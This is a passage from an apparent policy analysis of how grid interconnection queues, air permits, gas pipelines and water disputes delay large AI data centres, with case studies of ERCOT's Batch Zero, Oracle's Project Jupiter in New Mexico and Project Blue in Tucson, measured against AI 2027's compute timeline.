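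A change in subsidies could drive out many solar developers at once, so the bursts of withdrawals don't prove that one withdrawal causes the next. In Heidari's simulation, chain reactions stayed small unless projects were very closely linked, and the worst case disappeared when the remaining projects shared the cost proportionally. The repeated studies are well documented, but a runaway collapse of the queue is mostly a theoretical risk.

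### Power plants wait in a different queue

Many of the waiting times in articles about data centres are for power plants. The best-known US figures, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cover only generation and storage. About 2,061 GW of this capacity was seeking a connection at the end of 2025, and projects that opened in 2024 and 2025 took a median of 5.2 years from request to operation. The four-year average that Lovely cites is for customers who want to draw power.

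The dropout rates for power plants don't transfer easily to data centres either. Of the plant capacity for which developers requested grid connections between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 76%. ERCOT considered discounting data centre requests similarly, using the share of large computing sites that had opened when expected. It decided instead to plan around the projects that pass its new entry tests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

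The queue for new power plants still affects data centres indirectly, because a new line is of little use without enough generation to supply it. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. By November 2025, large users there were requesting 226 GW.

### Northern Virginia: from two years to seven

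The average wait for a 100 MW grid connection in Northern Virginia is seven years, according to Lovely, and Cleanview reports that it used to be two. With a seven-year wait, a site that has to be running by December 2027 would have had to apply by December 2020, more than four years before *AI 2027* was published. A developer who applies now would get power in late 2033.

The region still added more than 1 GW of data centre capacity in 2025. The developers of those sites had probably applied for connections when waits were shorter, so the number of openings can stay high for years after waits lengthen for new applicants. A company with spare capacity under an old agreement also has grid capacity that a newcomer can't get quickly at any price.

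Part of the increase has the same causes as elsewhere. Individual projects have grown, the number of requests has overwhelmed grid operators, and large transformers are slow to arrive. Northern Virginia also has the world's largest cluster of data centres, which already uses about a quarter of the state's electricity, and each new request would add to the load on the same part of the grid.

Generation is getting scarcer too. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, holds auctions to set what power plants are paid to be available. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $14.7 billion for 2025/26. Heidari attributes the rise to growing demand, plant retirements and a change in how PJM rates plants. New lines within Virginia would relieve local congestion but would not make up for the shortage of plants.

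A developer who needs power this decade may do better to build elsewhere. Amazon seems to have taken a little over three years to go from looking for land in Indiana to running 1 GW there. That is less than half as long as the wait in Northern Virginia for a tenth of that power. The comparison overstates Indiana's advantage, because Amazon began its search in 2022, before demand for connections rose so sharply.

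### Texas: 446 GW of requests

The Texas queue has grown so fast that its total is a poor guide to how much will be built. It held 63 GW of requests from large users at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025. Lovely puts it at about 410 GW in April 2026, while ERCOT's report for that month gives 445.8 GW. By August, Governor Greg Abbott was citing 474 GW. By comparison, the record demand across the whole ERCOT grid is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

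ERCOT's April figures show how early most of these projects are:

| Status in April 2026 | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to switch on but not yet running | 3.2 GW | 1% |
| Running | 5.9 GW | 1% |

Dean's forecast implies 27 GW for 2027. If Texas hosted a third of that, it would have to connect 9 GW in one year, 50% more than the total for all the large users that ERCOT counted as running in April.

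The Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to separate serious projects from speculative ones. The utility AEP Texas now asks applicants for a study fee, money for construction up front, and proof that they have financing and control the site. They also have to disclose their plans for generation and whether they have made overlapping requests, since a developer can ask for power in several places while intending to build in only one.

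These requirements did not stop people from applying. Requests more than doubled between November 2025 and August 2026. The filters work later, by deciding which requests ERCOT has to plan for. In June 2026 state regulators approved a new procedure called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all qualifying sites of 75 MW or more together and shares out the available capacity. It sorts them into three groups:

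- "Base load" projects keep the capacity that earlier studies gave them.
- "Studied load" projects may get all, part or none of what they asked for.
- "Excluded" projects have to wait for a later batch.

The energy research firm Enverus expected 55 projects, totalling 21.7 GW, to qualify for Batch Zero. That is about 5% of the queue, which suggests the filters are strict. But AEP Texas alone reports 41 GW of contracts that comply with Senate Bill 6, nearly twice Enverus's estimate for the whole state. Either many of those contracts belong to projects that aren't ready for the study, or the estimate is too low.

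Enverus also points to a security requirement of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site. That is about half a percent of the cost of the finished building, which would be about $5 billion at the usual price for a powered shell. The requirement should deter a speculator who has little more than an option on some land, but a rich company could easily afford to hold several places in the queue.

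A conditional place in Batch Zero may not add any new capacity. At Pecos, in West Texas, the data centre company Core Scientific received base-load status for 300 MW that was already running. A further 300 MW is "studied load", and the company won't know its final allocation until the process ends, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*.

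On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre request before ERCOT could approve more connections. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that developers who don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with 200 GW of future demand, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (ABC13 Houston, 2026).

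Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BloombergNEF estimated the pause could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion. That is about $300 million per gigawatt, the cost of some 20 days of delay at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. ERCOT sent out its classifications on 3 September, 27 days late, but many were conditional on the developer passing verification. Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, so some projects have probably lost more than 27 days.

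Under the June schedule, ERCOT tells each project its allocation in spring 2027, and developers have until about June to post security and prove control of their sites. ERCOT then publishes the final transmission plan in the fall. This order should reduce restudies because uncommitted developers have to drop out before ERCOT settles the plan.

Any lines that first appear in the plan will come too late for *AI 2027*'s December 2027 deadline. Texas data centres that open by then will have to rely on existing lines, upgrades already under way or their own power. Enverus counts 23 projects, totalling about 12 GW, that have bypassed the queue with on-site generation.

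### What a year's wait costs

No national record shows how long data centres wait for a grid connection, which makes it hard to compare the grid with other sources of power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a November study by Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), uses waiting times for power plants instead. It assigns each state the median time from request to operation in its grid region between 2018 and 2023, which gives waits of 2.5 to 5 years.

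They then price the delay by what the chips could have earned:

**Cost of delay = number of chips × idle hours × rental price per chip-hour**

The study uses $2.40 an hour, the market rate for renting an H100. For 100,000 chips, a year's wait costs 100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion. A site of that size needs 131 MW, so a year's wait costs about $16 billion per gigawatt, about three times the $5.5 billion implied by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

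The higher figure is probably too high for most developers. It counts rental income without deducting the cost of the chips, and a developer who expects the delay can buy the chips later or install them somewhere else. Newkirk and colleagues argue that the rental price is more likely too low for a company training its own leading models, because it wouldn't rent out its chips at that price.

At these prices, waiting costs more than electricity. Grid power is usually the cheapest option if delay is ignored, but when the study includes the cost of delay, off-grid solar panels with batteries are cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in about 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

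These rankings depend on the assumed waiting times. The study assumes that solar sites are running after two years and that developers have no trouble getting the land, which can be thousands of acres for a large site. It leaves out the cost of upgrades that a large grid customer may trigger. Its longest assumed wait is five years, which is probably too short for Northern Virginia. In places where a utility can connect a data centre faster than a power plant, the study makes the grid look worse than it is.

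### Federal orders, and no shorter waits so far

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to consider national rules for connecting large users. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing procedures or propose better ones, rather than proposing a national rule as many lawyers had expected. According to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), the orders would have little immediate effect on data centres. The order to PJM suggests that "large" should mean 50 MW or more (FERC, 2026). FERC has no such authority over ERCOT, whose grid is largely separate from the rest of the country.

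The operators had 60 days to respond, but five asked for more time and FERC gave them up to 90 extra days. They filed their proposals on 16 November. According to Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, PJM wants to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review. This makes sense because a new plant in the right place can remove the need for a power line. Even if FERC approves the plan, it would speed up only the studies. Utilities would still have to get permits, order transformers and build.

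FERC had already ordered PJM in December 2025 to create three new transmission services for data centres at power plants, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) explains. In January 2026, FERC approved special procedures for large users in SPP, the grid operator for much of the central US. These are the federal changes most likely to show early results, but a developer who applied under the SPP procedures in February would have been waiting only ten months by December. The November PJM proposals can't have shortened anyone's wait yet.

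### Connecting sooner by accepting interruptions

A grid that is full on only a few hot afternoons has room for another data centre during most of the year. Texas has long let power plants connect before it reinforces the wider grid, cutting their output when lines are full. Batch Zero extends this approach to customers, so a data centre can use part of the grid before the upgrades are finished if it lets ERCOT automatically reduce its power when local lines are overloaded. A site that generates some of its own electricity can also count that towards the capacity it needs.

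Going by the cost estimates above, accepting interruptions in order to connect sooner looks like a very good bargain. If ERCOT switched a site off completely for 5% of the year, the owner would lose 5% of its computing, so it would take 20 years of such interruptions to lose as much as a one-year wait. Newkirk and colleagues reach a compatible result for off-grid sites, where raising availability from 99% to 99.9% would cost more than the extra computing is worth in every location they tested.

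Flexibility helps much less when a developer uses it to request a smaller connection. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) calculates how far a developer could reduce a data centre's maximum draw from the grid while still completing all its work. Spending $100 million on solar panels and batteries reduced it by only about 6%. With a $10 million budget, letting the site postpone 5% of its load by an hour raised the reduction from 4.43% to 4.84%, though it also cut the battery needed by two-thirds. AI data centres run at a nearly constant level all day, so they have no large peak to move.

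The main difficulty with accepting interruptions is that nobody can promise how many there will be. A site that expects to lose 100 hours a year may lose far more once its neighbours connect to the same line, and lenders and customers may refuse that risk. An interruption can also stop a training run that uses thousands of chips at once. Batteries or backup generators would reduce these losses, but they cost money, and the generators need air permits that allow the extra running hours. A customer that accepts interruptions also still needs a substation and a line to its site.

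Grid operators also need to control the reductions in demand. Data centres often switch to backup power when the voltage dips, and ERCOT reported in June 2026 that four groups of large users could together cut their demand by more than 3.2 GW during a disturbance. A sudden loss that large can destabilise the grid, so ERCOT is working on stricter tests of how large computing sites respond to faults. Developers will then have to demonstrate more before they connect.

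Regulators have been more willing to let customers choose flexibility than to let grid operators impose it. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, FERC approved a service in SPP that large users can take without guaranteed transmission. In October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large users who had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. Texas is the larger test of voluntary flexibility, but developers there won't learn their Batch Zero allocations until spring 2027 at the earliest.

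## Project Jupiter in New Mexico: air permits and a gas pipeline

Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus near Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is designed to run without the grid, but in early November 2026 it had neither an air permit for its power plant nor a supply of gas. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that some of its buildings were already standing but had no power.

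Project Jupiter had funding and a customer. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus of four large buildings. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) estimates a capital cost of $66.3 billion for 1,750 MW of IT power. Construction started in the last quarter of 2025, as publicly scheduled, and operations were scheduled to start in the last quarter of 2026.

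### Two plants just under 250 tons

The original plan was to power the campus with two groups of gas turbines, the East and West microgrids. On 17 November 2025 the developer, Acoma LLC, applied to the New Mexico Environment Department for an air permit for each. It asked for limits on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, just below the 250 tons a year at which a plant is classed as a major source. The department replied in December that both plants could emit far more than that, according to state letters reviewed by Knuhtsen and colleagues.

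| Plant | Requested limit (tons a year) | Room below 250 tons | State's estimate of possible emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 248.90 | 1.10 | 521 |
| West | 249.97 | 0.03 | 388 |
| Both | 498.87 | none | 909 |

The department considered the limits too close to the threshold to enforce. At 388 tons a year, the West plant would use up its 0.03-ton margin in about 40 minutes. The East plant would have to stay below half of what the state thought it could emit, and the operator would have to prove every year that it had done so. Acoma had not decided which machines to use. It proposed 34 turbines for the West plant, from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase".

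If the state had rejected the limits, each plant would have needed a major-source permit. The split into two plants mattered just as much, because federal rules generally count neighbouring plants as one source if they belong to the same industry and the same company controls them. Counted as one source, the campus would have been far over the threshold even with both plants inside their limits.

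The state accepted the applications as complete on 22 January 2026 and had until 22 April to decide. About 7,155 public comments arrived, and two state lawmakers asked for a public hearing. In late March the environment secretary, James Kenney, agreed to a hearing and moved the decision to 21 July, News From The States reported. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that the state also cited Acoma's plan to amend its applications, so the developer caused part of the delay. By comparison, Texas had approved Crusoe's smaller gas plant at Abilene in six days.

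### The switch to fuel cells

On 3 March Oracle was still defending the turbines. In *Building a sustainable future in New Mexico* (2026), it said it expected actual emissions to be well below the permitted levels and might add fuel cells on the way to the state's 2045 climate target. On 27 April it dropped the turbines and announced that up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy would power the whole campus as a single microgrid (Oracle, 2026).

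Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide. The new application's target was about 37 tons a year. ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter* reports Oracle's claim of a 92% cut, which matches the drop from the combined 499 tons allowed under the two earlier limits. The campus no longer needed to be split in two to stay below the major-source threshold.

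Fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide. The developers asked for permission to emit more of it than the state's three largest cities combined, according to Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026).

Oracle presents the change to its power plan as a response to local concerns. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (Robin, 2026), an Oracle manager concedes that residents were asking why they should believe a company whose story had changed. SemiAnalysis calls the change an emergency pivot forced by permitting delays. This explanation is more convincing, given what Oracle was writing in March, although residents' complaints had also helped slow the permits.

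The switch from turbines to fuel cells restarted the state's review, so the developers could expect a decision in November instead of July. The switch would still have been worthwhile if the turbine permits were going to fail, and it would have delayed the project by only a few months if the gas had been on its way.

### The pipeline loses its fast route

Fuel cells, like turbines, need gas, and all of it was to come through one new pipeline, the Green Chile Project. The pipeline is 17.77 miles long and would cost about $60.2 million, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's figure for the campus. It could deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units). If the fuel cells turn about half of the gas's energy into electricity, running all 2.45 GW would use the pipeline's entire capacity.

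The pipeline company is Transwestern, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer. In September 2025 it signed a contract for gas to start flowing on 15 August 2026. It planned to meet that date by using a blanket certificate, a standing federal approval that lets a pipeline company build smaller projects without applying for each one. The company gives notice of the project, and if nobody protests in time, the project is authorised the day after the deadline for protests (Federal Register, 2026). If someone does protest and doesn't withdraw the protest within 30 days of the deadline, FERC, which also regulates interstate gas pipelines, decides on the project individually.

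Transwestern gave notice on 29 January 2026, more than four months after signing the contract. Protests were due by 13 April. If nobody had protested, Transwestern could have started building on 14 April, four months before the gas was due.

The pipeline's first setback came on 20 March, when the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let it cross state trust land, which the state manages to earn money for schools and other public institutions. Energy Transfer asked the land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, to reconsider, but she refused again on 15 July (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). She cited environmental concerns and the small amount the trust would earn (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

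The fast federal route, a blanket certificate, failed next because Transwestern hadn't supplied a required finding from the state's historic preservation office that the project would not affect historic properties. FERC's staff protested the omission on 13 April, according to FERC's *Transwestern Pipeline Company, LLC; Notice of Staff Protest* (2026). The company had until 13 May to fix the problem, but it missed the deadline after asking unsuccessfully for more time. Two days later FERC opened a full review under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act and asked for an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no such route was workable, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

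The document might not have kept the pipeline on the fast route anyway. Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *Green Chile Pipeline Triggers Protest* announced a protest by three environmental groups, and the consumer group Public Citizen filed its own. Even if FERC's staff had withdrawn their protest, the others could have forced an individual decision.

### How one delay caused another

By May, a delay to the pipeline would have delayed the project, because the pipeline had no approved route, while the fuel cells could plausibly get an air permit within months. In August Transwestern told FERC that the pipeline would open on 1 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

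The pipeline then began to delay the air permit as well. The state had scheduled the fuel-cell permit hearing for October at a chaotic online meeting, where moderators repeatedly ejected a resident who was representing himself in a lawsuit over the project (KANW, *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit*, 2026). The developers asked for an earlier date, and the hearing officer moved the start to September (KANW, 2026).

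New Energy Economy, a Santa Fe clean energy group, responded that the state could not sensibly permit a power plant with no authorised fuel supply. Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter hearing officer reverses course on air quality permit application* reports that the hearing officer first ordered the developers to answer questions about other legal sources of gas, then changed his mind. The group took its argument to the state Supreme Court, which paused the hearing in August and on 1 September refused to let even part of it resume, News From The States reported. The court unanimously lifted the pause on 17 September, after the planned start date of 14 September had passed, according to Salas (2026) in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.

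A month later, state staff noted that new modelling of the fuel-cell plant had doubled the estimated concentrations of some pollutants in the surrounding air, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The state checks these concentrations separately from yearly tonnage, so a plant can emit far less than 250 tons a year and still fail the concentration check. Oracle responded by promising to cut the site's emissions by more than 30%.

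By the end of October, neither the department nor the hearing officer wanted to rule under a timetable that Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic. In early November, the state and the developers jointly asked for a later hearing, the first time the developers had asked to slow the air permit down.

Oracle is considering trucking in gas as a way around the pipeline (Gentin, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, 2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas and that Oracle has supplied a site near Salt Lake City this way for over a year.

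A large trailer of compressed gas holds several hundred dekatherms, so the first 100 MW would need a few dozen loads a day and the full campus at least several hundred. Trucks could plausibly supply enough gas to start one building but not to run all four. The project would still need an air permit, so the permit returns to the critical path if Oracle uses trucks.

### 2027, 2028 or 2029

The published dates for Project Jupiter differ by about two years, partly because they refer to different milestones.

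| Source | Date of estimate | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' original schedule | 2025 | Start of operations | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 17 April 2026 | 2.2 GW of facility power complete | Last quarter of 2028 |
| Oracle | 10 June 2026 | Delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | 18 June 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| Epoch AI | 31 July 2026 | 1,750 MW of IT power | Last quarter of 2028 |

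Oracle and Epoch AI could both be right if the first building opens in 2027 and the last in 2028, but neither date is possible if the site first gets power in 2029.

Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that FERC's files did not support Oracle's date, and events since June support their view that the project would run late. The land commissioner refused the route again in July, the pipeline was not in place in August when gas was due, and the air permit was also delayed. In April, Epoch AI reported foundations in the ground and 0 GW running. In November its description of the construction was out of date, but there was still no capacity running.

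Their 2029 date is less well supported, because FERC has moved faster than a delay of that length would suggest. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) scheduled its study of the pipeline's effects for publication on 4 September, 16 weeks after the full review began. By early October, New Mexico's attorney general was attacking that review as "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). FERC's notice also gave other agencies until 3 December to make their federal decisions on the pipeline. Approval around that date would be much too late for the original contract but could still allow gas to flow in 2027.

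Transwestern's February date looks too early. If crews could start only after 3 December, they would have 60 days to lay nearly 18 miles of pipe, and they would still need the right to cross the land. The project could have its first power later in 2027 if the state grants the air permit early that year and trucks or a finished pipeline supply the gas. Oracle can now keep its promise of the first half of 2027 only if nearly every step goes as planned.

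Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gives the leading company about 10 GW at the end of 2027, and a finished Project Jupiter would supply more than a fifth of that. Epoch AI projects that the campus will be complete a year after the forecast's date, and if Knuhtsen and colleagues are right, it will contribute nothing before 2029.

### What federal reform could have changed

On 23 July 2025, before the project's developers had filed any applications, President Trump issued an executive order to speed up projects like this one. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, told agencies to exempt more data centre work from environmental review and told the EPA to ease its permitting rules. It covers both data centre buildings and the gas pipelines they depend on.

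FERC has also narrowed its reviews. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in the *Seven County* case that an agency may limit its review to the project in front of it and leave out upstream and downstream effects. FERC's chairman at the time called the ruling "huge" (Landry 2025, *FERC to implement new environmental procedures after Supreme Court ruling*). EnergyNow (2026) reported that in June 2026 FERC stopped requiring an analysis of cumulative impacts, which are a project's effects combined with those of other past and future projects.

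These changes probably shortened the Green Chile review, but they also gave opponents an argument. The state's lawyers object that FERC studied the pipeline without properly examining the data centre it would serve. Their case is stronger because the pipeline has no other customer, though the *Seven County* ruling will make it hard to win in court.

The next table sorts the project's main delays by who caused them.

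| Delay | Who was responsible | Could federal changes have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing ordered on the turbine permits, decision moved from April to July | New Mexico, and partly the developer | No |
| Refusal of state trust land | New Mexico | Only indirectly |
| Missing historic-preservation finding | Transwestern, under a federal rule | Partly |
| Full pipeline review from May | FERC | Mostly |
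| Court pause on the air hearing | New Mexico | Indirectly, by approving the pipeline sooner |
| New review for fuel cells | New Mexico, after Oracle changed the design | No |

Congress imposed the duty to consider historic properties, but FERC set the rule on when the historic finding is due and could have relaxed it. FERC is now moving in that general direction. In October 2026, six months after its staff protested against this pipeline, it proposed an easier approval route for gas pipelines, including broader use of blanket authorisation (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*).

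A faster federal certificate might also have helped the pipeline cross state land. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a company with a federal certificate can take state-owned land for a pipeline if it pays the state. New Mexico could still contest how the ruling applies to trust land, but the land commissioner's refusal may not be final, and FERC's decision may matter more to the route.

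The EPA's proposed changes to air permits would have done little to speed up Project Jupiter. Letting construction start earlier would not help, because the buildings are already ahead of their power supply. Dropping the federal requirement for hearings on minor permits would not stop a state from ordering them, as Kenney did for the turbines because so many people had commented. The developers also did not follow the example of xAI, which ran turbines in Memphis before getting permits for them.

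If FERC had authorised the pipeline in April, and Transwestern had obtained the land and built on time, gas would have reached the campus in August 2026. But the fuel cells would still have had no air permit in early November, so federal reform could not have kept the campus to its original opening date. It might have saved a few months if Oracle is right about 2027, or about two years if Knuhtsen and colleagues are right about 2029.

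## Project Blue in Tucson: water and land

Project Blue, a campus on the edge of Tucson, Arizona, lost its water supply before construction began, so its developer, Beale Infrastructure, changed the cooling system and continued with the project. Beale now says it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

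The site is 290 acres of desert beside the Pima County Fairgrounds. Beale planned up to ten buildings there, drawing 400 to 600 MW in total, and has a contract for the first 286 MW. The Arizona Daily Star reports that county memos from 2023 named Amazon Web Services as the future operator. Even if Beale meets its date, the first phase will have taken at least five years from early planning.

### Why Beale needed the city

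The land lies outside Tucson's city limits. Beale wanted to cool the buildings with treated wastewater from the city's utility, Tucson Water, and offered to pay about $100 million for an 18-mile pipeline and other works to supply it. The site would have used drinking water for up to two years, until the pipeline was ready. In AZ Luminaria's *Project Blue data center pushes ahead in Pima County* (2025), a city spokesperson explains that the site could get city water only if the city annexed the land.

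On 17 June 2025, Pima County rezoned the land and agreed to sell it to Beale. On 6 August, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected annexation. Critics had argued that the city could not enforce Beale's promises about water.

The council could refuse to supply water, but its vote could not stop the county's land sale. The sale was conditional on annexation, but Beale alone could waive that condition, and it did, This Is Tucson reports. One county supervisor told Axios that only criminal or fraudulent conduct would have justified stopping the sale (*Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025).

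### How much water was at stake

Arizona measures water in acre-feet. One acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and supplies about three homes for a year, according to state figures in GovTech. The table combines figures from the City of Tucson's July 2025 fact sheet, *Project Blue*, with later ones from the Arizona Daily Star.

| Use or supply | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Original design, first phase | 440 |
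| Original design, whole 290-acre site | 870 |
| Original design, with a second site inside the city | 1,910 |
| New design, limit in the state's well permits | 96.5 |
| New design, Beale's estimate | 17–22 |
| One typical 18-hole golf course in Pima County | about 435 |
| Tucson's supply of reclaimed water from 2026 | 32,000 |

The city had enough water for the project. The two sites together would have taken 6% of its reclaimed water and at most 1% of Tucson Water's whole supply. US agriculture used about 112 million acre-feet of water in 2023, according to Epoch AI, roughly 2,000 times the 53,000 that data centres used directly. In September 2026, as a Colorado River shortage forced deep cuts in Arizona, researchers said data centres were not the cause, according to Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026).

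The new design should use about 95% less water than the first phase of the old one, but it uses groundwater from two wells rather than treated wastewater. The city lost the pipeline, which could have replaced up to 306 acre-feet a year of drinking water at a municipal site along the route. That is at least thirteen times what Beale expects to pump, so the refusal may not have saved Tucson any drinking water in the long run.

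### Trading water for electricity

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In a modern AI data centre, liquid carries the heat from the chips to a loop of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Both common designs recirculate this water, but they differ in how they transfer its heat to the outside air.

In an evaporative system, a chiller works like a refrigerator, moving heat into a second loop of water that runs through a cooling tower. Some of this water evaporates and carries the heat away, so the operator has to keep adding more. In what developers call a closed-loop system, fans blow outside air over the chiller's hot coils instead. This loses hardly any water, but the chiller needs more electricity, especially on hot afternoons. Beale expects to fill its loop with one to three million gallons (3 to 9 acre-feet) and replace the water every five to ten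 years.

Some operators cool with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only when it is hot. The original Project Blue was probably designed to work this way, because removing 286 MW of heat by evaporation all year would take about 3,000 acre-feet of water, nearly seven times the 440 that Beale planned to use.

Epoch AI's estimate for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, gives a rough idea of how much extra electricity closed-loop cooling uses. The developer, Vantage, reports 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the site needs about 2 GW of facility power because Texas summers are hot and closed-loop cooling is less efficient than evaporation. The 0.6 GW difference is not all due to the choice of cooling, since any data centre needs some cooling and lighting and loses some power in transformers and backup systems.

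Epoch AI doesn't say how much of the 0.6 GW comes from the heat and the closed loop, but its usual ratios allow a rough estimate. At its general ratio of 1.3, a site with 1.4 GW of computers would need 1.82 GW, so the heat and the closed loop together would add 0.18 GW. At the 1.4 it uses for companies other than the big cloud providers, the site would need 1.96 GW, and the two would add 0.04 GW. The extra power needed compared with evaporative cooling could be larger, because the usual ratios already include some closed-loop sites.

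Beale changed the design without asking for more power, and told the county that "less energy is made available for computing." If the change raised the ratio of facility power to IT power from 1.3 to Shackelford's 1.43, the first phase would run about 200 MW of computers instead of 220. Over five years, losing those 20 MW would reduce computing by as much as opening five months late. If the ratio was already 1.4 before the change, the loss would be only about 4 MW.

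Water is cheap compared with computing. According to the City of Tucson's web page *Project Blue*, the city planned to charge about $750 per acre-foot, on top of its normal rates, to replace the water the project used. For 440 acre-feet, the charge would be $330,000 a year. At the rental price that Newkirk and colleagues use, even 4 MW of computers would bring in more than $60 million a year before the cost of the chips. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer evaporative cooling wherever they can get the water.

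### How many months the refusal cost

The refusal directly cost the project between one and five months. The table compares the timetable before the vote with what followed.

| Milestone | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Final land approval | City zoning vote planned for 18 November 2025 | Land sale closed on 24 December 2025 |
| Breaking ground | 2025 or 2026 | Planned for January 2026, under way by April |
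| First operation | As soon as 2027 | 2027 in the December 2025 plan, 2028 in the April 2026 plan |
| First phase complete | 2028 or 2029 | End of 2028 |

The low estimate is the five weeks between the city's planned final vote and the closing of the land sale. The high estimate runs from that planned vote to April 2026, when KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction* reported that crews were clearing the site. The high estimate generously assumes Beale would have started work as soon as the city approved the project.

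The delay was short partly because Beale also needed approval for its power. The utility, Tucson Electric Power, applied on 25 August 2025, and state regulators approved the contract on 3 December. By then Beale had announced the new cooling system. If the power contract would have taken until December anyway, the council's vote delayed the project by only three more weeks.

The first operating date slipped further, from 2027 to 2028. Both dates give only the year, so the delay could be anything from a few weeks to nearly two years. The vote can't have caused all of it, since four months after the vote Beale still expected to open in 2027. But some of the later trouble came from the new design. Amazon withdrew because it "can't live with air cooling", according to one of three unnamed sources who spoke to the Arizona Daily Star, and Beale began negotiating with Meta.

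The completion date has hardly moved. In November 2025, Tucson Electric Power (2025) expected to start supplying power in 2027 and reach the full 286 MW by the end of 2028, which is also the completion date Beale gives now. The later opening matters more for a scenario that needs computers by December 2027, because the site will now provide none by then.

Getting water for construction caused a more visible interruption. Crews clearing desert land have to spray it with water to keep down the dust. In late April 2026 a contractor used a Tucson Water meter to fill its trucks, and the city manager demanded two acre-feet of water credits in return. The contractor lost access to the meter, the county cited it for dust on 8 and 11 May, and Beale paused work while the contractor looked for another source. In July a local recycling business stopped selling water to the crews after a public backlash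 (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*).

Opponents have also gone to court. A judge rejected their claim that the county had hidden the purpose of the rezoning, and they planned to appeal. The state's attorney general is challenging the power contract. *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval of Tucson Electric Power*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, argues that the contract unlawfully lets the two companies set rates between themselves. Neither case had stopped construction by October 2026.

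### Finding a site

A gigawatt campus needs roughly a square mile of land, which is 640 acres.

| Campus | Area | Planned facility power | Acres per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Blue | 290 acres | 0.4–0.6 GW | 480–730 |
| Abilene | 875 acres | 1.2 GW | 730 |
| Shackelford County | 1,200 acres | 2 GW | 600 |

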